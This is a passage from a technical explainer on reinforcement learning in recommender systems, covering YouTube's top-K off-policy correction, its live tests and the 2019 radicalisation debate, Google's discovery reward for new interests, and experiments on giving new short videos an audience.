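Training should now raise the return from videos that appear on the page, so q replaces π in the update, which becomes (q/β) R∇log q. By the chain rule, ∇log q equals (dq/dπ)(π/q)∇log π. The q's cancel, leaving the old update times one extra factor:

(π/β) × K(1 − π)^(K−1) × R∇log π

The factor K(1 − π)^(K−1) is the derivative of q with respect to π. It measures how much a small increase in a video's probability π raises q, its chance of reaching the page. YouTube used K = 16, and at that value the factor falls steeply as π rises.

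| Probability π | Chance of being on the page | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 13.8 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 0.0005 |

When a good video has a 1% probability, training increases that probability almost 14 times as strongly as before. At 20%, the video is already on nearly every page, so more probability would add little, and the increase is about half as strong as before. Above 20%, it soon falls to nearly zero. This leaves more probability for other videos with high returns.

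In a second ten-item simulation, the system could recommend two items. One item earned a reward of 10, another earned 9, and the other eight earned 1 each. The standard correction put almost all the probability on the best item, while the top-K correction also gave a substantial share to the second-best. For K = 2, the top-K objective is highest when these two items have probabilities of about 53% and 47% and the others have zero, so the two most probable items are the right pair to recommend.

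The correction lets the recommender include more good videos, but they can all be similar. Under the assumption that returns are independent, a sixteenth cooking video is worth the same whether the other fifteen videos are about cooking or other subjects. If the sixteen videos with the highest returns for a viewer are all about cooking, the ideal page contains only cooking videos. Topic variety has to come from elsewhere, such as the viewer's mixed history or a later stage that arranges the page.

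### Exploring without random videos

Reweighting requires at least a few showings of a video, which exploration provides. Epsilon-greedy's random picks were tolerable on Yahoo's page because editors had chosen every article in the pool. A random pick from YouTube's catalogue could be unsuitable for the viewer or in a language they don't speak. Chen and colleagues ruled out epsilon-greedy because it would probably lead to inappropriate recommendations.

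YouTube's recommender uses Boltzmann exploration, sampling videos according to their softmax probabilities rather than always taking the most probable ones. The live system first retrieves the M highest-scoring videos, where M is much larger than the number it needs. It always keeps a few of the most probable and fills the remaining places by sampling from the others. A video rated slightly below the top few is therefore still recommended fairly often, but one outside the top M never is.

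This form of exploration is cautious, and in one respect cruder than LinUCB's. LinUCB gives an article extra chances when the system knows little about it. Boltzmann exploration uses only the score, so a video that scores low because nobody has seen it gets no more chances than one that scores equally low because people disliked it. Boltzmann exploration also tends to stay near a user's known interests, because the scores reflect them.

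### The live tests

The candidate generator was one of many at YouTube, and the ranking model decided which of its candidates appeared on the homepage or in the panel beside a playing video. Each test ran for several days while the generator kept training on data less than 24 hours old. The main measure was view time, the time users spent watching videos. Each improvement went into production before the next test began, so each row of the table has a different baseline and the gains can't simply be added up.

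| Change | Compared with | View time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling recommendations | Same model, always showing the most probable videos | No significant change | – |
| Training on exploratory data | Equal amount of data without exploration | +0.07% | – |
| Off-policy correction | Training without importance weights | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | Off-policy correction alone | +0.85% | −0.16% |

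To test whether exploration produced better training data, the researchers divided users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. The first two groups received the most probable videos, and the last received sampled ones. One model trained on data from the 90% and the 5% without exploration, and the other on data from the 90% and the 5% with it. The models had equal amounts of data, and only about one example in twenty differed between them. An ordinary A/B test would have missed the benefit of better data, because both models would have learned from the same logs.

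A gain of 0.07% is about two and a half seconds for someone who watches an hour a day. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the data, because sampling alone had made no significant difference to viewing in an earlier test. But an effect this small could easily have gone unnoticed in that test, so some of the gain may have come from the sampled recommendations themselves. Chen and colleagues expected the benefit to grow once all users received sampled recommendations.

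The result for off-policy correction comes closest to measuring the breadth of recommendations. The researchers ranked videos by how often the uncorrected model nominated them, then counted the corrected model's nominations. The share going to videos outside the top ranks nearly tripled, so the correction weakened the "rich get richer" effect, in which a model nominates a video because earlier models did.

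View time didn't change significantly, but users viewed 0.53% more videos, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that people enjoyed the service more. That reading is generous, because the same total time spread over more videos means about half a percent less time on each, which could equally mean that people gave up on more of them or chose shorter ones. With the top-K correction, users instead watched slightly fewer videos, for about 1% longer each, and Chen and colleagues count this as an improvement too. These opposite changes can't both show more enjoyment by the same measure, and neither test asked users whether they enjoyed the service more.

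Further tests varied K. Over five days, view time was 0.66% lower with K = 1, which is equivalent to the standard correction, and 0.35% lower with K = 2 than with the production setting, K = 16. K = 32 did about as well as K = 16. In a follow-up test, K = 8 did 0.15% better than K = 16.

### A horizon of hours and a breadth of nominations

Chen and colleagues describe their aim as long-term user satisfaction, but they trained on a return that summed rewards over only 4 to 10 hours. A video therefore gets a lot of credit for keeping someone watching late into the night, but no extra credit for making them more likely to come back next week. Of the four goals called long-term value, this return matches the one with the shortest horizon, which is more use later in the same session or day.

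Tripling the share of less common videos among nominations doesn't show that individual users watched a wider range of subjects. The share is an aggregate figure, and users never see the list of nominations. The ranking model could still have filtered out most of the less common videos. Even if it didn't, chess fans might have gone from famous chess videos to obscure ones. The increase in videos viewed doesn't show a wider range either, since it counts videos regardless of subject.

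The tests therefore give good evidence that the correction counteracted an arbitrary historical bias in the nominations, but no evidence about whether anyone's viewing became more varied. Google later gave the same kind of system a bonus for discovering new interests.

### "A different state"

The system became widely known in June 2019 through "The Making of a YouTube Radical", a front-page article in The New York Times by Kevin Roose. The article followed Caleb Cain, a college dropout who turned to YouTube for information and ended up watching far-right videos. Roose had found YouTube's executives reluctant to discuss how recommendations kept people watching. According to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube’s ‘rabbit hole’ recommendation algorithm* (2019), his breakthrough came from a highly technical conference talk by a Google Brain researcher, which had fewer than a thousand views on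 YouTube.

The speaker was Minmin Chen, the paper's first author. *How YouTube’s algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers* (Ditum, 2019) repeats the remark that drew the most attention, "We can really lead the users towards a different state". Chen was contrasting this with recommending familiar content. Roose's article called the system "a kind of long-term addiction machine", a phrase repeated in The American Conservative's *Down, Down, Down the YouTube Rabbit Hole*. The article described the system as an attempt to keep people engaged for longer by predicting which recommendations would expand their tastes.

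"State" here is a technical term from Markov decision processes. It means the system's summary of the user, which changes whenever the user watches anything, even a tenth video on the same subject. This makes the remark less sinister. Still, its contrast with familiar content does suggest leading people to something new, and the criticism doesn't depend on the wording.

On the central point, that the system served engagement, the paper bears Roose out. Training rewarded users' activity after a recommendation, and view time was the main test of success. The paper doesn't support the idea that the 2019 system expanded tastes, whether for good or ill, because nobody measured them. It also gives little reason to think that the algorithm could plan a conversion over months. With a horizon of 4 to 10 hours, a change of outlook that pays off in watch time next month adds nothing to the return. Many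 evenings of locally successful recommendations could still add up to such a change, but the training wouldn't have aimed at it. (A much longer horizon could create an incentive to change what users want.)

Hmm Daily's *Shocking YouTube Defense Makes No Sense* (2019) quotes YouTube's response from Roose's article. YouTube officials denied that recommendations steered users toward more extreme content. They said that in internal tests, people who watched one extreme video then received, on average, more moderate recommendations. They declined to share the data.

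That addresses the charge about extremism but not the one about engagement. It is also weak evidence on extremism, because from an extreme starting point almost any mixture of recommendations will be more moderate on average. Hmm Daily objects that the test doesn't measure what happens to people who start with moderate videos. If recommendations sent people in both directions at equal rates, far more would still move toward the extreme, because the moderate audience is larger.

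*A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) collects other arguments YouTube made at the time. The company argued that extreme content did not produce more engagement, that view time was only one factor in its algorithm, and that users could ignore its recommendations. It had also announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those promoting fake cures. By December, it said this had cut watch time from such recommendations by 70%.

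*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) later tested the steering charge more directly. Automated accounts first copied the viewing of real users, then some kept copying while others followed the recommendations by fixed rules. On average, relying only on recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the users chose themselves, especially for heavy consumers of partisan videos. When accounts switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting their earlier preference within about 30 videos. This is strong evidence that the recommender doesn't generally pull people toward partisan content. But the study covers the system after the changes of 2019, so it can't show what Cain's recommendations were like before then.

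### Later systems

In the same month as Roose's article, another Google team published *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a different method of optimizing for long-term engagement, called SlateQ. SlateQ explicitly estimates the long-term value of each video and works in the ranking model instead of a candidate generator. A slate is the set of videos offered at one time. To calculate a slate's value, SlateQ multiplies the probability that the user clicks each video by the engagement expected from that click onward, then adds up the results.

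Suppose video A has a click probability of 0.3 and video B has one of 0.2. If a click on A brings 5 minutes of viewing and a click on B brings 6, a ranker that counts only immediate viewing time scores them 1.5 and 1.2 and puts A first. But if A tends to end the visit and B tends to lead to more viewing, the long-term value of a click might be 8 minutes for A and 15 for B. The scores are then 2.4 and 3.0, so B ranks first.

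Breaking the slate into single videos makes learning much easier. In one simulation with 20 items and slates of three, a method that treated every slate as a separate action had to learn about 1,140 slates. It produced 2.2% more engagement than random recommendation, while SlateQ produced 6.3% more than random and trained about six times as fast as the other method. In another simulation, SlateQ outperformed random recommendation by 5.8%, compared with 4.5% for a system that maximised immediate engagement. SlateQ did better by recommending higher-quality items, which kept the simulated users in the session longer.

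On YouTube's homepage, Ie and colleagues replaced the ranker's prediction of immediate engagement with SlateQ's estimate of long-term engagement and left the rest of the network and its inputs unchanged. The estimate included later visits, up to a limit measured in days, and discounted them by the time that had passed. In a three-week test on a small fraction of users, sessions had significantly more engagement time than under the production model. The live results covered engagement and where on the page it came from, but not the variety of what people watched.

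Google researchers also changed what the REINFORCE recommender was rewarded for. They tried rewards based on predicted survey answers, and they looked for behaviour that could stand in for return visits, which are rare and hard to trace to any one recommendation. Minmin Chen's publications page at Google Research summarises a 2022 paper on these stand-ins. The team searched user logs for patterns that predicted which of the users who started out visiting equally often would visit more over the next five months. Using these patterns as rewards improved long-term user experience in several live tests. This extends the goal from hours to months without lengthening the algorithm's own time horizon, provided that the patterns cause people to return and aren't merely correlated with returning.

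The one-step weight remained a weakness of the 2019 method. In 2022 Minmin Chen, Can Xu and colleagues published *Off-Policy Actor-critic for Recommender Systems*. Actor-critic methods train a second model, the critic, to estimate the return from a recommendation. An off-policy critic can in principle estimate the return under the new policy, whereas the 2019 system had to use the returns observed under the old recommenders.

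Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (July 2026) address the same weakness by restoring some of the missing ratios. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, they trained a candidate generator on Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion interactions with a music service. A like earns a reward of 1, and listening to a whole track earns 0.1. The return covers one unbroken run of recommended tracks, with γ at 0.9. Each weight is the product of the ratios for up to ten consecutive recommendations, starting with the current one. If the new policy is half as likely as the old one to choose each of the next two tracks, those two ratios alone cut the weight to a quarter. The weight falls because the rewards that followed are weaker evidence of what the new policy would achieve.

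The researchers had no live service to test on, so they estimated each policy's return from the logs. They preferred a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines reweighted real rewards with a model's predictions of how users would react and is accurate if either part is accurate.

| Training method | Estimated return per session |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next track | 0.605 |
| Predicting the next track the user would like or finish | 0.618 |
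| REINFORCE without correction | 0.613 |
| REINFORCE, one ratio | 0.625 |
| REINFORCE, ten ratios | 0.631 |

Most of the benefit comes from having a correction at all. Going from one ratio to ten adds 0.9%, and going to fifteen loses a little of that gain. Differences this small need a live test, especially because two other estimates put the return of the ten-ratio policy at 0.54 and 1.47. The policy still scores higher than the methods that predict the next track on all three estimates.

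Matveev and colleagues capped each weight at 0.5, although an example that the two policies are equally likely to produce has a weight of 1. A neglected track that the new policy is ten times as likely to choose as the old one therefore counts no more in training than a track that both are equally likely to choose. The correction can still reduce the influence of sessions that the new policy is unlikely to produce, but the cap removes most of its ability to broaden recommendations by giving neglected tracks more weight. At YouTube, giving neglected items more weight nearly tripled the less common nominations.

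## Google's reward for discovering new interests

The YouTube recommender of 2019 had no special incentive to find new interests, because a video on an unfamiliar subject earned credit in the same way as one on a favourite subject. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, gave the same kind of system extra reward when it recommended something outside a user's recent topics and the user responded well. (This is the full version of the paper in which Xu and colleagues defend exploration for its own sake. Google's website lists it under a slightly shorter title.)

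The paper builds on the 2019 REINFORCE system, which ran on YouTube. It describes its own platform only as a commercial one that serves billions of users, a description that fits YouTube.

### Three ways to encourage exploration

The first method adds an entropy bonus to the training objective. Training then maximises the expected return plus α times the entropy of the policy's probabilities over single items, which is highest when every item is equally likely. In the simplest case, with one recommendation, the best policy gives each item a probability proportional to exp(return/α). If two videos have returns of 10 and 9, the best policy without the bonus always picks the first. With the bonus, it picks the second 12% of the time at α = 0.5 and almost half the time at α = 10.

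The bonus does not depend on what the user already knows, so for a football fan it is the same whether the second video is another football match or a first chess lesson.

The second method, the discovery reward, multiplies an item's return by a constant during training if the user responds positively to the item and its topic is absent from her recent activity. In the live test, the constant was 4 and "recent" meant the past seven days.

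Research on exploration more often adds a fixed bonus for surprise. A small example shows the difference, with returns measured in minutes watched and an added bonus of 10.

| Video | Plain return | Multiplied by 4 if new | 10 added if new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar topic, watched for 12 minutes | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| New topic, watched for 10 minutes | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| New topic, watched for 1 minute | 1 | 4 | 11 |
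| New topic, ignored | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With the added bonus, a new-topic video that the user abandons after a minute counts for nearly as much as a familiar one that she watches for twelve, and even a new-topic video that she ignores earns 10. The multiplier gives an ignored video nothing and keeps the ten-to-one ratio between the two that she watched. It still makes it easier for unfamiliar topics to score well, since three minutes on a new topic count for as much as twelve on an old one.

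The multiplier applies to the whole return, including later viewing. If a user watches a two-minute gardening video and then an hour of their usual football, training also quadruples the credit the gardening video gets for the football. The discovery reward therefore also amplifies the credit for ordinary session length.

The third method adds one bit to each event in the user's history, marking whether the user responded well to a new topic. The bit is meant to help the recurrent network that summarises the user detect new interests and act on them. A gate in the network controls how strongly each event changes the summary. With the discovery reward alone, the gate averaged 0.174 for discoveries and 0.159 for other events. With the bit added, the averages were 0.177 and 0.141, so the gap more than doubled, mainly because other events now changed the summary less.

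### Four measures of quality

Most of the paper's measures depend on topic clusters. Chen and colleagues counted how often users consumed two items one after the other, turned these counts into a list of numbers for each item, and grouped items with similar numbers into 10,000 clusters. A "topic" is a group of items that people tend to consume in succession, and it may not match a subject that a person would name.

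- Accuracy is mean average precision over the top 50 recommendations, which rewards a list for placing items the user went on to consume near the top. If she consumed the first and fourth items, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, for an average of 0.75.
- Diversity is the share of pairs in a list whose items come from different clusters. A list of five football and five cooking videos has 45 pairs, of which 20 match, so its diversity is 0.56.
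- Novelty is −log *p*, where *p* is the share of all users who have consumed an item, averaged over the policy's recommendations. It measures obscurity, regardless of what the particular user knows. The reported values leave out a constant and are negative, with values closer to zero meaning more obscure items.
- Serendipity is the share of recommended items that come from a cluster outside the user's past year of activity and that also earned a positive response.

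Novelty therefore measures item exploration, and serendipity measures user exploration. Chen and colleagues calculated diversity and serendipity by content provider, such as a particular food blogger, as well as by topic.

### Equal diversity, unequal results

Each offline run used nearly a billion user histories, with 1% held out for evaluation, and a catalogue of the 10 million most popular items of the previous 48 hours. The live tests compared each method with the plain REINFORCE system, except for the marker, which was tested against a system that already had the discovery reward.

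| Method | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Item novelty | Topic serendipity | Enjoyment in live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | 0.070 | 0.784 | −10.16 | 0.037 | – |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.817 | −9.61 | 0.038 | No significant gain |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.861 | −9.13 | 0.033 | Slightly worse |
| Discovery reward, by topic | 0.063 | 0.860 | −10.25 | 0.044 | Significant gain |
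| Discovery reward, by provider | 0.059 | 0.807 | −10.21 | 0.039 | Neutral |
| Discovery reward by topic, plus marker | 0.063 | 0.859 | −10.20 | 0.046 | Significant further gain |

The entropy bonus at 0.5 and the discovery reward increased topic diversity almost equally, cutting the share of pairs in a list that came from the same topic from about 22% to about 14%. But serendipity fell with the bonus and rose by 19% with the discovery reward, and only the discovery reward improved enjoyment. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that diversity or novelty alone doesn't necessarily improve the user's experience, and hypothesise that serendipity does.

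The discovery reward helped the system find topics that were new to the user, but it left novelty, a measure of how obscure the recommended items are, almost unchanged. It therefore produced user exploration with hardly any item exploration.

The comparison at α = 0.5 doesn't isolate serendipity, because accuracy was also much lower with the entropy bonus (0.053 against 0.063). Users may have disliked the less relevant recommendations. The weaker bonus, α = 0.1, is a better control. Its accuracy of 0.064 nearly matches the discovery reward's, its serendipity is close to the baseline's, and it brought no significant gain either. This is evidence for the hypothesis, although the weaker bonus also produced lower topic diversity than the discovery reward.

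The provider test suggests the same thing. Rewarding new providers raised provider serendipity from 0.078 to 0.087 but topic serendipity only to 0.039, and enjoyment didn't change. But the five variants differ in several measures at once, so a different mix of accuracy and diversity, rather than serendipity, could also explain the results.

The offline scores have their own weakness, because an excellent suggestion that the user had never come across counts as a miss.

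A positive response to an unfamiliar cluster also does not capture everything people mean by serendipity. In *The Serendiptionnaire*, Binst and Smets (2026) define serendipity as a fortuitous encounter with content that is both refreshing and enriching. A song that reminds someone of their childhood can qualify, and so can a new angle on a favourite subject, which Google's definition would usually exclude. Automatic measures of serendipity also correlate poorly with users' judgments. In Kang and Zhao (2025), the best language-model scores had a correlation of only 0.215 with user study results, and conventional measures did no better than the simplest language-model scores.

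### Wider tastes or more viewing

The live test of the discovery reward ran for six weeks. Each week, users in the treatment group interacted with more topic clusters than those in the control group and had higher entropy in their topic shares. Both gaps widened over time. Chen and colleagues call this a learning effect, in which users keep finding new topics and engaging with them.

This is better evidence of individual breadth than anything in the 2019 tests, because it is based on what people consumed and how much of it came from each topic.

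But the treatment group also came back on more days, and with 10,000 clusters, weekly entropy tends to rise with the number of videos a user watches. Suppose a user's tastes are spread evenly over 100 clusters. If she watches 10 videos in a week, her measured effective number of topics will be about 9, because 10 videos can't cover more than 10 clusters. If she watches 20, it will be about 18, even though her tastes haven't changed.

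Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) illustrate this concern in another Google paper, *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*. They followed low-frequency visitors for five months. As some of them became frequent visitors, the number of topics they consumed and the entropy of their topic shares both rose, but their interests became more concentrated. The researchers measured concentration by subtracting the logarithm of the number of topics from the entropy, which gives zero for an even split and a negative number for an uneven one. For example, a person with topic shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94 and scores −0.45, while a person who divides her time equally between two topics has a lower entropy, 0.69, but scores 0.

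The discovery reward caused the rise in entropy in the 2021 test, since Google assigned users at random. It is unclear how much of the rise came from broader tastes and how much from more visits. Comparing users over the same number of items would help separate the two.

A second difficulty is defining what counts as new. With the seven-day window, 19% of the recommendations in the data qualified for the multiplier, compared with 12% with a one-year window. More than a third of those that qualified under the seven-day window were therefore returns to topics the user had consumed within the past year but not the past week. A system could earn the reward by rotating a person's existing interests, which would make a week's viewing more varied without introducing new interests.

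Even when novelty was measured against a year of a user's history, about one recommendation in eight led to a "new" interest. Few people develop interests at that rate, so many of the clusters must lie close together. A recommendation that moved a user from one cluster of guitar lessons to another could earn the multiplier. The reward favours such small steps, because neighbouring and remote clusters earn the same multiplier and users are more likely to enjoy a neighbouring one.

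In the 2022 paper, the same team tried a variable multiplier on an item's return, exp(5 × the change in entropy), where entropy is calculated over the user's past two weeks. For a user who has watched ten cooking and ten football videos, the multiplier is about 2.2 for a first chess video, 1.5 for a second, and close to 1 for another cooking video. This reward therefore encourages the system to follow up a new interest, whereas the 2021 multiplier applies only to the first encounter. In live tests, it improved enjoyment and a proxy for visiting frequency. It also raised the number of topics consumed, and the gap over the control grew over time. The published live results don't include concentration.

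Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023) tested exploration on Meta's short-video service in *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System*. They added an upper-confidence bonus to the ranking score of topics that a user had seldom received. Users then received recommendations from more of the 30 broad topics used to measure diversity. Because these topics are broad, the increase is stronger evidence that the recommendations covered distinct subjects than a count of 10,000 clusters, though it measures recommendations rather than viewing.

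The Meta test also shows that shared training data can hide the benefit of exploration. For three weeks, both groups used one ranking model trained on everybody's data. Video plays rose in the exploring group, but the advantage then shrank, as the researchers had expected. When they trained a separate model for each group for two more weeks, the advantage grew again, to around 0.5%. YouTube avoided this problem in 2019 by training its two models on different data.

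*Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a change, now in production at YouTube, that corrects predictions of user satisfaction for the advantage that familiar creators and genres have. It reports that the share of watch time spent on content new to the user rose, while total watch time stayed level or rose slightly. More viewing can't explain that result, so it is stronger evidence that people changed what they watched than the 2021 trend in entropy is.

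### From casual to core users

Chen and colleagues judged long-term experience by whether users came back. They divided users into four groups by how many days they were active in a two-week period. Casual users were active on one to four days, and core users came much more regularly. When they tested the marker, significantly more casual users became core users than in the control group.

This result is weak evidence for the link the paper draws between serendipity and long-term experience. The control group already had the discovery reward, so the result shows only the effect of adding the marker, which raised serendipity slightly, from 0.044 to 0.046. The marker could have helped for another reason, such as by summarizing each user's history better in general.

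The test also lasted only two weeks, the same length as the period that defines a casual or core user, and a user who is active for two weeks may not stay active. In the 2022 study, only 2.3% of low-frequency visitors became frequent ones within five months, and the median time to do so was 14 weeks. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from an industry workshop, concludes that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment for checking such proxies.

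Return visits may also depend on what sort of variety people find. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Wang, Ryzner and colleagues at Pinterest looked for behaviour that preceded a lasting rise in activity. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days a week for the next two weeks. Light contact with many categories seemed to predict such a rise, but it predicted the opposite once the researchers adjusted for how much each person had seen. Deep engagement across different categories predicted a rise both before and after this adjustment.

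These are correlations, but they suggest that a click on an unfamiliar topic is a poor sign of a new interest. The discovery reward offers some protection because longer views earn more than brief ones, but any positive response triggers the multiplier.

Even if people return for longer, the measure can't show whether they are glad they did. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends that outsiders survey users on whether they regret their time on a platform. Google reported no such survey for any of its tests.

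### Diversifying by intent

The 2021 methods gave every user the same incentive to explore. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2025) describes a later YouTube trial of a method for predicting when a person wanted something unfamiliar. The method worked at the last stage of the system, which arranges the page. A model estimated the probability that the user would prefer a video from a channel she had never watched (an "exploration intent") or from one she had (a "familiarity intent").

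The algorithm fills the page from the top. For each position, it multiplies a video's ordinary quality score by a factor that reflects how likely the video is to satisfy the user's intent. It then updates the intent probabilities as if the user had rejected the chosen video.

For example, suppose a user has a 60% chance of wanting a familiar channel and a 40% chance of wanting an unfamiliar one. Each video has a 30% chance of pleasing her if it fits her intent, and all quality scores are equal. The first place goes to a familiar channel. If she rejected that video, the chance that she wants a familiar channel would fall to 51% by Bayes' theorem, so the second place would also go to a familiar channel. After a second rejection, the chance would fall to 42%, and the third place would go to an unfamiliar channel.

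The system raises the intent factor to the power of 0.02 before multiplying, so a video that is twice as likely to satisfy the user's intent gains only 1.4%. Intent therefore mostly affects the ranking of videos that are similar in quality.

Overall enjoyment rose by 0.09% and daily active users by 0.05%. Users watched more channels that were new to them, returned to those channels more often, and consumed more topic clusters, with all three gains growing during the trial. The control system already included a treatment similar to the 2021 one, so these were further gains. ("Enjoyment" at YouTube combines time spent, survey answers and checks on content quality, so a rise in it is partly a rise in use.)

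A second version treated each creator as a separate intent. The number of items consumed across the site rose by 0.04%, while the number of distinct pairs of user and topic cluster rose by 0.13%. If people had only watched more of the same mix, the pairs would normally have grown no faster than the items. By this rough comparison, people seem to have watched a slightly broader range of topics as well as more items.

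The positive results seem to conflict with the 2021 finding that rewarding new providers had no effect on enjoyment, because the first intent trial also defined exploration by provider, in this case the channel. Timing may explain the difference. On pages where the model predicted a fairly strong intent to explore, the new system showed about as many unfamiliar channels as the control, but users watched 4% more from them.

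### When users have had enough novelty

YouTube also varied the exponent that sets the strength of intent diversification. As it rose from 0.005 to 0.04, users consumed more topics and more content from new channels, while the predicted relevance of the page fell. Daily active users peaked at 0.02.

In an experiment with over 600 people, *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* found that users respond non-linearly to exploration, and that mixing a moderate amount of it into a list had little effect on immediate satisfaction.

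Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, call the limit exploration saturation, the point at which a user's expected benefit from further exploration levels off or falls. They ran four standard recommenders on public film ratings from MovieLens and listening histories from Last.fm, then sorted each user's recommendation lists by how varied they were. They measured benefit mainly by hit rate, the share of lists that contained the item the user chose next. On Last.fm, one conventional model's hit rate fell steadily as variety increased, while a neural model's rose and then levelled off. Users with short histories reached saturation earlier.

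The last finding would matter most for design, because it implies that services should recommend less novel content to new users. But it could be an artifact of the method, which marks a user as saturated at the first increase in variety that brings no improvement. People with short histories have few recommendations at each level and often no hits at two levels in a row, which the method would count as saturation even if more variety would have suited them.

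The study also didn't control how much exploration each user received. A model may produce a varied list because it has little information about the user, which would also make its predictions miss more often. The hit rate measures how well a list predicted a choice the user made without seeing the list, so it is weak evidence of how she would have responded to something unfamiliar.

Live tests were more encouraging for casual users. The marker increased the number who became core users. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a later test with language models, in which casual users accounted for most of the gain in satisfied watch time.

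YouTube's intent model suggests that the limit on novelty also depends on when a person is watching. A person's average interest in exploring was fairly stable from day to day but varied a good deal from hour to hour. People were more likely to explore late in a long session, perhaps after catching up with their usual channels. A single cap on novelty for each user would not account for this variation.

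## Google's short-video platform: finding an audience for new and little-seen videos

Google's discovery reward led people to topics that were new to them, but the videos it recommended were hardly more obscure than before. Su and colleagues studied item exploration, in which a platform gives new and little-seen videos an audience. They ran their tests on one of the largest short-video services, which has billions of users and billions of videos. They don't name the service, but their description fits YouTube Shorts.

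Item exploration benefits users indirectly. Someone first has to watch an untested video. If it turns out to be good, the main system starts recommending it, and other people enjoy it later. Su and colleagues tested separately whether exploration helps more videos succeed and whether a larger stock of successful videos keeps users satisfied.

### Splitting users and videos together

An ordinary A/B test randomly divides users into two groups, gives one the new system and compares their behaviour. Both groups draw on the same catalogue. If the exploring group discovers a good pottery video, its likes enter the shared data, and the old system soon recommends the video to the control group too. The control group benefits from the discovery without being shown the videos that did poorly. The comparison therefore includes the engagement lost to exploring but misses much of the gain, and such tests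 often show a neutral or negative effect on engagement.

The experiment can prevent this by splitting the videos as well as the users. In the paper's example, 5% of users and 5% of videos go into the exploring arm, and a different 5% of each go into the control arm. Users get recommendations only from their own arm's videos, so a video discovered in one arm can't be recommended in the other. A creator's videos usually all go into the same arm, because the success of one can help the others.

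The test has to include the same percentage of new videos as of users. If a service receives 10 million new videos a week and can give them 100 million trial views, each video gets ten. A test group of 5% of users supplies 5 million trial views. Spread over all the new videos, that is one view for every two videos, far too few to discover anything. Limiting the test to 5% of the videos gives each one ten views, as in a full launch.

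This design leaves the recommender with fewer videos to show people in the test. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Snap in *The Price of Isolation*. They ran the same recommender in every group and varied how many creators' new posts each group could see. Users who could see new posts from only 10% of creators spent 12.3% less time on new posts than users who could see those from 70%. The effect on their whole feed was roughly a tenth as large.

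The two arms of Google's test had equally small catalogues, so most of this loss cancels out in the comparison. But the test measures the effect of exploration on users who have a twentieth of the normal catalogue, and an additional good video may be worth more to them than to other users.

In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) decided against the design at Pinterest partly because user engagement can't be measured accurately with only a fraction of the catalogue. Dividing all of Pinterest's content across search and two recommendation feeds would also have cost too much, and the harm to users would have limited how many tests could run at once.

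### Success after the boost ends

An exploring system gives new videos more views by design, so view counts alone would be weak evidence that it helps them find an audience. Su and colleagues instead measure how videos perform after their exploration boost ends. Once a video has received a set number of positive interactions, it graduates, meaning that it loses the boost and has to compete for ordinary places. The discoverable corpus is the number of videos that then receive more than a chosen number of further positive interactions within a chosen period.

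Suppose videos graduate at 50 positive interactions, and the threshold for the discoverable corpus is 100 more in the following week. A video that earns 120 in that week counts toward the corpus, while one that earns 30 doesn't, however many views it received through exploration.

In the test, the exploring arm reserved places for videos that were recent or had few positive interactions, and the control arm did not. For these places, one model nominated videos similar to those the user had watched, and the usual ranker ordered them. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a reserved slot of this kind in more detail. A model that relies on the videos' content nominates 50 candidates, and a filter removes those that have graduated. Thompson sampling on early click rates cuts the rest to ten, and the main ranker picks one.

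The reserved places greatly increased the discoverable corpus.

| Further positive interactions | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The bottom rows are the most informative. If exploration had mostly promoted mediocre videos, the gain would have shrunk toward zero at the higher thresholds. Instead it stayed near 50%, so the explored videos included about as large a share of major hits as the others. (The table comes without confidence intervals, and very few videos can have reached 10 million.)

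Su and colleagues found that the gap between the arms widened over time because creators in the exploring arm made more videos that succeeded. The increase therefore reflects both better discovery of existing videos and a larger supply of new ones.

Some other videos probably lost viewers as a result, since 50% more videos reached each level of success and people's viewing time is unlikely to have risen that much. Su and colleagues don't report which ones. In a one-month test of their own slot, which also split users and videos together, Wang and colleagues found that time spent on small creators' videos rose by 5.5%, while total time on the platform fell by 0.12%.

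### Hiding part of the catalogue

Su and colleagues tested whether a larger discoverable corpus matters to users by making the catalogue smaller. They measured satisfied daily active users, the number of people who visit on a given day and have interactions that a model of survey answers predicts they would call satisfying.

The test ran for four weeks, with 5% of traffic in each arm and the same recommender in both. In one arm, the system hid a random share of the videos from each user and kept the same ones hidden throughout. The hidden videos differed between users, so no video disappeared for everyone. The candidate generators nominated extra videos to replace those the filter removed. With 20% of the catalogue hidden, for example, a generator that normally nominates 100 videos would nominate 125 and lose about 25. The ranker therefore had about as many candidates as usual, but from a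 smaller catalogue.

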